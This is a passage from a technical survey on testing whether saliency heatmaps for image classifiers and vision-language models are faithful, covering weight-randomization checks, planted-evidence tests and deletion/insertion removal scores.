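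In statistical terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct heatmap should look different from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
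- They placed two small ImageNet photos together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on all three tasks. With the added shapes, it highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. With the espresso and the baboon, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both for a random one. Plain gradients did equally well, so the results on these tasks don't favor either method.

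These results show, from a few examples, that guided backpropagation's heatmap can change when the model's weights change. On ordinary photos, however, the heatmap stayed the same, so someone with a photo of one large object still can't tell whether the heatmap reflects the model. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too easy to separate good heatmap methods from bad ones.

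### Why some structure survives

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test disagreed with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photos. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient and integrated gradients when the weights were scrambled, but it was clearly better at finding regions that lowered the classifier's confidence when blurred. They give two main reasons for the disagreement.

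One is that noise does well on the test. For matching patches of heatmaps A and B,

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about 0 and the second fraction is close to 0. SSIM is then very low, which counts as a strong pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the plain gradient's success may come from this.

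The formula has the opposite effect on blank patches, where both heatmaps are 0 everywhere. Both fractions equal 1, so the patch counts as a perfect match. Grad-CAM heatmaps are often blank over much of the photo. This may explain why, in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM stayed about as similar to its original as guided backpropagation did when measured by SSIM alone.

The second reason is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the scrambled upper layers. If φ doesn't respond to plain grass, the upper layers can't either, whether trained or scrambled, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues scrambled everything above the 12th layer of VGG-16 and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Grass and the surface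 of a lake stayed dark, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible.

Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when the weights are randomized. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another of the same size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding a positive contribution from the stronger one. Bright regions of the heatmap therefore often stay bright, even though the network's answer is now meaningless.

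In some networks, scrambling a layer hardly changes the answer either. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer near the top, the logits of the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals, and so did the heatmap. Because the output was still similar, a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong. Transformer blocks have skip connections too, so scrambling one block of a VLM may be a poor test of its heatmaps.

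*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a version of relevance propagation, by scrambling the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16. The resulting heatmaps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The convolutional layers below kept their trained weights, so the heatmaps may well reflect what those layers respond to. But the top layers turn these responses into class scores, and a heatmap that doesn't depend on the top layers can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

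Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should give only a yes or no on whether scrambling affects the heatmap, and shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They also recommend keeping the signs of the scores, citing Sundararajan and Taly's reply that integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept.

### How the measure decides the verdict

Testing whether a heatmap changes requires a measure of similarity, and different measures can give opposite answers. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) scrambled all the weights of small vision transformers trained to classify medical images. The table gives the average similarity of 28 pairs of heatmaps per method. The last column is the overlap between the top-scored tenth of the patches in the two heatmaps, which would be about 0.10 if they were unrelated. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, and one version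 also uses gradients.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine similarity, RISE looks completely independent of the weights. By the other two measures, its heatmaps before and after have nothing in common.

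Cosine similarity is high whenever all the scores are positive and close in size. In the two-number bus example, RISE gave the front and side numbers 9.75 each, the glare 7.00 and the road 7.25. Suppose a scrambled model gave the same four regions 7.00, 7.25, 9.75 and 9.75, in that order. The two heatmaps highlight opposite regions and their rank correlation is −0.89, yet their cosine similarity is 0.95. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the high baseline score that every region shares.

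A rank correlation near zero doesn't prove that RISE depends on the weights either. Angelakis used only 128 masks per heatmap, while the original method used 4,000 to 8,000, and the RISE heatmaps of the unscrambled networks had almost no correlation with occlusion (0.011). These heatmaps may have been mostly sampling noise. Making two heatmaps of the same unscrambled network, each with a new set of masks, would show whether they were. If those also disagree, the disagreement after scrambling isn't evidence that RISE depends on the weights.

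The measure in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) has a different limitation. The study scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation, so if every score keeps its size but changes sign, the correlation is −1 and the measured change is 0. Ten layers are also a larger share of a small network than of a large one, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

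Artefacts that look alike can also hide a change in the heatmap. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scrambled three networks that draw boxes around objects. Guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern with one of them, Faster R-CNN. Because the grids resembled each other, SSIM stayed fairly high even when the pattern had moved to another part of the photo.

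They also scored the heatmaps by eye over 15 detections, with 7 as the top score for sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation got 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. It got 7 on EfficientDet-D0 because guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at ReLUs, and that network has none, so the two methods are the same there. Many transformers also use smoother functions in place of ReLUs, so software that modifies only ReLUs would return the ordinary gradient labelled as guided backpropagation. A method's result on one network is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

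To repair the test, Binder and colleagues suggest comparing heatmaps only at pixels to which the unscrambled layers respond, or leaving out the part of the heatmap that travels through skip connections. They concede that this would have to be worked out for each type of network, whereas the original test applies to any. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations instead of the heatmaps. It treats each calculation as a distribution over routes from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between these distributions. This distance separated trained from scrambled networks even where their heatmaps looked alike. It can show that a method's calculation depends on the weights, but this is little help to a user who sees only the heatmap.

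### A shift that the model cancels out

The opposite fault is a heatmap that changes when the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose someone adds a constant m to every pixel value and adjusts the network to cancel it:

S₁(x) = w · x + b

S₂(x + m) = w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = S₁(x)

The two networks give the same output for every photo, so their heatmaps should match. Kindermans and colleagues proposed this requirement, called input invariance, as a check on heatmap methods. A deep network can cancel the shift in the same way, through the constants in its first layer.

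If a single pixel has value 0, with w = 2, b = 1 and m = 1, the score is 1 in both cases.

| Method | Original pixel (0) | Shifted pixel (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 both times | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input fails because it gives zero importance to any pixel value of 0, and the shift changes which colour has that value. Integrated gradients passes only if its baseline shifts with the photo, and occlusion only if its fill value does. Grad-CAM at a late layer is unaffected because everything after the first layer stays the same.

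The constant can differ from pixel to pixel, so m could be a whole picture, such as a cat. The network would cancel the cat, but gradient times input would still multiply by it, so the cat could appear in the heatmap. Padmanabhan and colleagues report that Kindermans and colleagues showed in MNIST experiments that heatmaps can be deliberately manipulated this way. In practice, the problem is more likely to arise by accident, for example when two copies of a VLM expect pixel values on different scales but get the same all-zero baseline.

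### Scrambling part of a vision-language model

Nobody appears to have published a test that scrambles the weights of a text-generating VLM and compares the heatmaps before and after. Researchers have mostly relied on removal tests, as Gong and colleagues did with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The closest randomization test is on CLIP.

In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) tested whether the heatmaps from their method, M2IB, change when the model does. M2IB adds noise to the vectors at one layer and learns where it can add the most while keeping the match between image and text high. The places that need to stay free of noise form the heatmap. They scrambled the weights of CLIP's image and text encoders layer by layer, from last to first, and both the image and text heatmaps changed.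 The largest changes seemed to come from scrambling the 9th layer and earlier ones, as expected, since they had added the noise after the 9th layer.

They judged this test by eye, from example pictures. They also compared ordinary CLIP with a version trained further on chest X-rays, and reported that the further-trained version gave more accurate heatmaps. Comparing two working models is useful because a heatmap method might react to random weights but miss the smaller differences that matter when someone chooses between two versions of a model.

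In a VLM that writes text, a tester can scramble the image encoder and the language model separately. With a scrambled image encoder, the image tokens no longer hold a readable bus number, so a heatmap that still picks out the number must be getting its shape from the pixels or the network's design. Scrambling only the language model tests whether the heatmap reflects how the language model uses the image tokens. If the number stays just as bright, the heatmap is poor evidence that the language model used it. By Binder and colleagues' argument, some similarity between the heatmaps before and after this second test is acceptable, because the image encoder still responds to the same parts of the photo.

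A multimodal model whose language model has been scrambled writes nonsense, so the tester has to keep "14" as the answer and measure its log-probability by teacher forcing. The tester also has to compare the raw scores, because rescaling each heatmap to its own brightest point can remove large differences between them. If hiding the bus number lowers the log-probability of "14" by 3.5 in the trained model and by 0.01 in the scrambled one, the two rescaled heatmaps can still look identical.

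### Changing the question

Testing a heatmap by changing the text and keeping the same photo doesn't require access to the model's weights. Guided backpropagation was an early method to fail this test, producing nearly identical heatmaps for "cat" and "dog". For CLIP, Wang and colleagues show heatmaps of one photo that highlight different regions when the text changes, and Zhao and colleagues show heatmaps for verbs such as "holding" as well as for nouns. These are again selected examples.

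The September 2026 paper on *AnswerMap* reports a larger test of Qwen3-VL-4B on 800 photos, each with a description of an object. The model pointed to the object, and the researchers compared that point with the average position of the heatmap's scores. For attention, even in the best of the model's 36 layers, the average position stayed in a narrow band wherever the model pointed, and the correlation was only 0.224. Attention sinks are the likely cause. The correlation was 0.706 for T-MM and 0.665 for AnswerMap's 8 × 8 grid. Because the photo changed along with the description each time, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

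A controlled version would use the street photo with three questions:

| Question | Expected heatmap |
|---|---|
| "What number is on the bus?" | The original |
| "Which number does the bus show?" | Nearly the same |
| "What colour is the traffic light?" | Clearly different |

The rewording shows how much the heatmap varies when the meaning stays the same. If the heatmap changes as much for the rewording as for the question about the traffic light, the method is merely unstable. The new question should also concern another part of the photo. "What colour are the digits?" might correctly give the same heatmap as the first question, because the evidence is in the same place.

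Changing the question usually changes the answer, and therefore the score that the heatmap explains. To separate the two effects, a tester can keep the question and explain the score for "41" instead of "14", then keep "14" as the target and change the question. If the heatmap changes only with the target, it may reflect which image tokens resemble the answer word, with little influence from the question.

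### Blanking or swapping the image

AnswerMap kept the description and the model's original point fixed and changed only the image used to make the heatmap. With the right photo, the heatmap's value at the point averaged 1.36 standard deviations above the heatmap's mean. A blank image gave a completely flat heatmap, so this figure was 0.00. With a photo from another example it was −0.02. That heatmap had bright areas, but their average position was further from the point than the centre of the image was.

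So AnswerMap doesn't place the highlight from the description alone. The blank-image test could hardly have failed, though, because all row strips of a blank image are identical, as are all column strips. The swapped photo is a better control, because a method strongly biased toward certain positions could still have matched the point.

Changing the image is also a weak test of whether a heatmap depends on the model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* shuffles a photo's pixels and measures how much the heatmap changes. An edge detector would pass this test, or one that swapped in a different photo, because its output depends only on the image. It would fail a test that scrambled the model's weights or changed the question.

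Testing with a blank image is more informative for methods that could fail the test, such as attention maps and T-MM. A tester can give the model a blank image, keep the question and the answer "14", and make the heatmap again without rescaling it. If a patch is as bright as it was with the street photo, its brightness comes from its position or the text, since the blank image has no bus, number or sky.

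## Do heatmaps find evidence that is known to decide the answer?

A heatmap can depend on both the model and the photo and still highlight the wrong region. To catch this, a tester has to know the right region beforehand, which is rarely possible with an ordinary photo. In a planted-evidence test, the tester alters the training data or the input so that one region decides the output, confirms that the model uses that region, and then checks whether the heatmap marks it.

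### Making one region decide the label

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that prints a timestamp in the corner of its X-rays. Most of its patients have cancer, so a network could learn to use the timestamp instead of the tissue. But it might ignore the timestamp, since the tissue is informative too.

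They solve this by making the other evidence useless. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. In a two-class task, a network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r is 0.5. Next they add an artefact to every image whose new label is positive. A network that gets 95% of new images right must be using the artefact, because nothing else predicts the label.

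The heatmap's score is the share of its total that falls in the planted region:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

The region covers every place where the artefact could appear, even in images without one, because its absence is evidence for the negative class.

Zhou and colleagues planted five kinds of artefact in photos of pairs of similar bird species: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise and a watermark. They trained 100 networks, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, almost all of the heatmap total should have fallen in the planted region. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the total in regions that covered 40% of the photo, compared with the 40% expected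 from random scores.

The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so a heatmap for a negative answer may be especially misleading. SHAP also did better when the watermark text was larger, although people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. Attention weights did even worse in tests on written reviews. In beer reviews where only the words "a" and "the" revealed the label, these words made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention, even though the network was over 97% accurate.

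Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, which means training another model that is certain to use a known feature and checking whether the heatmap method finds that feature.

### When the model has two sources of evidence

An earlier experiment gave more encouraging results, but it was less certain what the correct heatmap should be. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network on these pictures. The network classified 97% of backgrounds correctly with no animal present, so the researchers treated a heatmap that highlighted only the background as correct. They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with it using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomization tests.

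Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The researchers also used a second reference, which weighted the background by each method's own heatmap for the background without the animal. Against this reference, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest. This reference is lenient because a method that highlighted the same arbitrary corner of the sky with and without the animal would match it.

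Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A network that is 97% accurate on backgrounds can usually answer without seeing the animal, but it may still use the animal when it is there. A heatmap that highlights the dog could therefore be correct.

A network can also ignore part of the evidence planted for it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes one that reached 100% training accuracy on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, but used only those at the edge. A test based on the assumption that the network used both would have wrongly failed a heatmap that left the centre dark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) relies on a weaker assumption. It varies how often a feature occurs in the training data, so that the feature should matter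 more to one network than to another, and checks whether the heatmaps reflect the difference.

### Why an unsuspected shortcut is harder to find

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether heatmaps help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to the images of one age group. They also used knee X-rays and dog photos, with stripes or a blurred background as alternative cues.

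To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that lacked it and measured how often the network switched to the class linked with the cue. They classified networks that switched more than 85% of the time as shortcut networks and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal. The table gives the SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
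|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's heatmap for a tagged image, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's heatmap for a tagged image, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks' heatmaps for an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps highlight a tag the network relies on. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. In the dog photos, the gradient heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the shortcut network (0.71).

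The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged X-rays, so no heatmap can highlight a tag. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' heatmaps look much alike. With the other methods they differ, but the difference doesn't indicate a tag, and the engineer usually has no normal network for comparison.

Someone who already suspects the tag can choose an image that contains it, make a heatmap for the class linked to it, and check one known spot. Someone who doesn't suspect it won't know which image or class to choose, or which bright spot to worry about. The user also has to work out what a bright spot stands for. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which searches VLMs for unexpected associations, notes that an earlier heatmap-based search didn't attach meaningful labels to the features it found. A bright patch on a sticky note could reflect its colour, its shape or the writing on it. A blurred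 background is even harder to identify, and the methods worked poorly on it even when the researchers knew about it.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Even if heatmaps contain the necessary information, people still have to notice it. In the original 2022 study, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 3 for a shortcut network and 4 for a normal one, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. Participants therefore trusted the shortcut network slightly less but didn't reject it. The only group that clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names in advance.

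Large VLMs rely on shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading associations in real-world questions about images, and the 15 models it tested frequently relied on them.

### A planted word in a document page

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, adapted the planted-evidence test for VLMs that process documents. Their main target was ColPali, which finds document pages that match a written query. ColPali computes a vector qᵢ for each query token and a vector dⱼ for each patch of the page. The page's score is

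score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Each query token thus contributes its similarity to the best-matching patch. ColPali's heatmap shows the similarity between one query token and every patch.

They argue that this map doesn't show which patches influence the model's output. As with other heatmaps built from patch vectors, a patch's similarity to a word may come from information elsewhere on the page, and later layers may not use the patch even when the similarity is high. Similarity is also calculated without using the model's output, so it can't show how changing the patch would affect that output.

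That last objection applies better to a VLM that writes answers than to ColPali, which computes its score from these similarities. But ColPali's heatmap can mislead in another way, because only the highest patch similarity for each query token counts toward the score. Suppose three patches have similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.20 to a query token. Only the first contributes to the score, although the second looks almost as bright. Hiding the first would lower the score by only 0.02, because the second would replace it.

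For the experiment, they generated four kinds of page and matched the grid to each model's patches:

- white patches with one black patch;
- white patches with a single word in one of them;
- a target word in one patch and a different word in all the others;
- a target word surrounded by filler text.

They moved the target through every position in the grid, with 20 repetitions, and checked whether the heatmap's brightest patch was the one with the target. They also recorded how far the brightest patch was from the target and what share of patches scored higher than the target.

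ColPali's heatmap was never brightest on the black patch, wherever that patch was placed, although the black patch often ranked near the top. An O-shaped area near the bottom left behaved differently from the rest of the grid. ColQwen, a similar retrieval model, was biased towards the bottom left, and its accuracy on the black patch ranged from 0% to 100% depending on position. Results generally improved as the pages looked more like real documents. Gemma 3, which had no retrieval training, did best on single words, while the two retrieval models did better on pages full of text.

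The retrieval models ranked the target lower when the other patches held a word with a related meaning than when they held an unrelated word. The share of patches scoring above the target rose by 3 percentage points for ColPali and 9 for ColQwen, but fell by 14 for Gemma 3. Zimmermann and Boussard suspect that retrieval training makes this confusion between related words worse by encouraging word-by-word matching.

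They conclude that similarity heatmaps are fragile and often misleading. Their evidence supports this well for anyone using the heatmaps to locate the relevant text, but less well as a claim that the heatmaps are unfaithful to the model. They traced the O-shaped area to a fault in ColPali's image vectors. If a patch there has the highest similarity to a query token, it does supply that token's part of the score, so the heatmap correctly shows an error in the model. Erasing the planted word and recalculating the page's score would show whether the heatmap or the model had failed. They also recommend gradient and perturbation methods as more faithful, but tested only similarity maps.

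### A test to run on one photo

A written word can change a VLM's answer without any retraining. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photos of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". In a matching set, they covered the word with the note's colour. When asked to choose between the object and the word, Gemma 3 4B was right on 97% of the photos with blank notes and 58% of those with words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 99% to 97%, so a heatmap test on these photos needs a model whose answers the words often change. Gemma 3 is convenient because gradient methods need access to a model's weights, and its weights are public.

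To run the test, take a photo of a clock beside a blank note and make a copy with "taxi" written on the note. Ask the model whether the picture shows (a) a clock or (b) a taxi. The pair is usable if the answer changes from clock to taxi, and still does when the two options swap letters. For the target score, use the logit of the taxi option minus that of the clock option. Then measure this score with the clock and the word each visible or hidden. Invented results might be:

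| | Word visible | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clock visible | 2 | −4 |
| Clock hidden | 5 | 0 |

The word decides the answer, but it isn't the only influence, because the clock pulls the score the other way. If nothing else in the photo matters, the heatmaps should look like this:

| Method | Word | Clock | Rest of photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6 | −3 | 0 |
| RISE | 3.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
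| Shapley values | 5.5 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, blank-note photo as baseline | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline without word or clock | Positive | Negative | Near 0 |
| Grad-CAM or T-MM | Bright | Dark | Dark |
| Optimised mask | Selected | Not selected | Not selected |

The blank-note baseline makes the test too easy for integrated gradients, because every pixel outside the word must get a score of zero. With the other baseline, integrated gradients could fail the test, and the pixel scores should add up to 2. A plain gradient has no fixed expected result because the model's output score may be saturated. Attention weights have no fixed expected result either.

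*AnswerMap* needs separate treatment because it asks the model a new question. If the query is "a taxi", the note should be bright only if the model treats the written word as a taxi when given only that strip. A language prior for "taxi" affects every strip equally, so it can brighten the whole map without moving the highlight.

Two further checks make the test stricter. The first reverses the target, so that it measures the clock's lead over the taxi. The Grad-CAM heatmap should then move from the note to the clock. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar change in CLIP for a photo of a cat with "dog" written on it. The heatmap for "cat" concentrated on the cat's face, and the one for "dog" shifted towards the writing.

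The second check tests for false alarms by replacing "taxi" with a word that hardly affects the target score, perhaps "hello", and making the heatmap again without rescaling it. If the note is as bright as before, the method is highlighting writing whether or not it influences the answer.

### From planted to natural evidence

A word on a note is compact, high in contrast and easy to separate from the rest of the image. The evidence in an ordinary photo may be spread over several regions or depend on how they are arranged, so a method that finds the word may still miss this evidence.

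Even in artificial images, it can be hard to say exactly which pixels matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) placed filled and hollow shapes on crowded backgrounds that gave no clue to the class. Because its classifiers reached about 99% accuracy, the paper treated the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap and any highlighted background as an error. But a hollow square differs from a filled one because the background is visible inside it, so a highlight there could be faithful.

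A similar problem affects a test that arranges several photos in a grid and checks whether the heatmap for one class stays in the cell containing that class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) shows a grid with two dogs in which one dog's features influenced the logit for the other dog's class.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, use a similar design with more natural evidence. They asked six VLMs whether a finding was present in an X-ray where experts had drawn a box around it. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and gave the same answer when the editor altered the background. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the questions passed these checks.

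None of the 11 existing methods found the boxes reliably. On one of the three datasets, a gradient-weighted attention method covered 99.9% of the boxed area, but only 39% of what it highlighted was inside the boxes, which means it highlighted nearly the whole image. Occlusion covered just 37% of the boxed area, and 60% of what it highlighted was inside the boxes.

Part of the failure came from converting heatmaps into boxes with a fixed threshold. Choosing the threshold separately for each method and model raised the average overlap from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. Xiong and colleagues reached 38% with a method that blacks out named anatomical regions one at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. This method barely beat occlusion on the dataset with the smallest boxes (14.9% against 13.6%), perhaps because whole anatomical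 regions are too large to match them.

The editing shows that the model needs something inside the box, but not that it uses the whole box. If a model recognises an enlarged heart from one edge, a faithful heatmap would highlight only that edge and get a low overlap score.

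## How well do heatmaps predict what happens when regions are removed?

In a removal test, the tester hides the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the target score falls. The test works on ordinary photos, without planted evidence. Most numerical comparisons of heatmap methods for VLMs rely on removal tests.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common removal tests along with RISE. The deletion test starts from the full photo and removes pixels in order, from the highest heatmap score to the lowest, running the model after each step. The insertion test starts with every pixel hidden and restores them in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, where f is the target score and k is the fraction of the image removed or restored:

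deletion score = ∫₀¹ f(photo without its top fraction k) dk

insertion score = ∫₀¹ f(top fraction k alone) dk

Better heatmaps have lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores. Xing and colleagues first rescale f to run from 0 for the fully blurred photo to 1 for the original, so that scores can be compared between more and less confident models.

Suppose the street photo has four equal regions: the front number, the side number, the road and the sky. The model gives "14" a score of 1 if at least one number is visible and 0 otherwise. The curves below list the score after zero, one, two, three and four regions.

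| Order in the heatmap | Deletion curve | Deletion score | Insertion curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front, side, road, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Front, road, side, sky | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Sky, road, side, front | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

Each score is the area under straight lines joining the points, so the two end points count half. The first heatmap's deletion score is ¼ × (½ + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.375. The second heatmap ranks the road above the side number, which worsens its deletion score but not its insertion score, because one number is enough to restore the answer. Deletion mainly tests whether the highly ranked regions are necessary for the answer, while insertion mainly tests whether they are sufficient.

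Both scores average 0.71 over all 24 possible orders, so a random heatmap would, on average, do as well here as one with an insertion score of 0.7.

If both tests use the same fill, deleting regions in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the reverse order. A heatmap's deletion score is therefore the insertion score of its reverse, so insertion minus deletion averages zero for random heatmaps. A negative difference means the heatmap would have done better with its order reversed. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) lists this difference among the standard measures.

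### When the score falls for the wrong reason, or not at all

As with perturbation heatmaps, the score may fall because the altered image looks strange, and how far it falls depends on what replaces the removed region. The shape of the highlighted area can also affect the score.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photos. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Guided integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.038) but ranked seventh on insertion (0.279). On CLIP's image encoder, Grad-CAM was second on insertion and again last on deletion. Grad-CAM probably does better on insertion because its blobs restore an object in connected pieces, which a classifier can recognise early. Pixel-level heatmaps are more scattered, so removing their top pixels leaves holes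 all over the object and disrupts its texture. If so, each score partly depends on how connected or scattered a heatmap is, and how that interacts with the test.

A VLM's language prior also affects deletion and insertion scores. Ky and colleagues consider a model that can answer from the text alone with full confidence. Its confidence stays at 1 however much of the image is missing, so every heatmap gets the worst possible deletion score and a perfect insertion score. In one of their examples, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and the heatmap is a human-drawn box around the racket, yet the deletion curve stays almost flat.

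They conclude that the test penalises a perfect explanation. But the box shows where the racket is, and the model may not have used that region. If the text was enough for the answer, no image region was necessary, and a flat curve is the correct result. The problem is that such questions can't be used to tell good heatmaps from bad ones, which is why Xing and colleagues left them out.

### Retraining after removal, and removal that is harder to detect

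Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called Remove and Retrain (ROAR) in 2018. They compute a heatmap for every training and test photo, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, train a new network on the altered photos and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on such images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. After retraining, a ResNet-50 still classified about 64% of ImageNet photos correctly with 90% of their pixels removed at random, compared with about 77% for intact photos. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than ranking pixels at random.

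ROAR has two weaknesses of its own. First, it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network reads only the front number of the bus, and the tester removes that number because a correct heatmap highlights it. The retrained network can learn to read the side number and stay accurate, so the heatmap scores poorly even though it was correct.

The second problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If the heatmap for "cat" is cat-shaped, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Yao Rong and colleagues (2022) found that this leak can distort the results, and proposed Remove and Debias (ROAD), which needs no retraining. It replaces each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the removed area harder to detect. ROAD works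 best when the hidden pixels are scattered. If a whole bus number is hidden, ROAD fills the area with a smooth yellow patch, which a VLM may interpret as a blank display.

Retraining is impractical for large VLMs. Testing eight methods at five levels of removal would take 40 training runs, and each method would need a heatmap for every training image. *AnswerMap* reports 0.18 seconds per T-MM heatmap for a 4-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor. At that rate, heatmaps for the 400 million images used to train CLIP would take more than two years, and occlusion would take ten times as long. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a VLM trained on photos with the evidence removed learns to answer from the text. Its accuracy would partly measure how guessable the answers are.

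### Judging a mask by the score it was optimised for

Xing and colleagues compared four methods on three VLMs without retraining the models. One of the methods, iterated integrated attributions (IIA), integrates gradients through a network's internal layers as well as its input. The table shows their results on the MMVP questions and adds the difference between the two scores.

| Model | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
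|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | −0.238 |
| | T-MM | 0.778 | 0.418 | −0.360 |
| | IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| | Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.445 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.160 |
| | T-MM | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.061 |
| | IIA | 0.576 | 0.551 | −0.025 |
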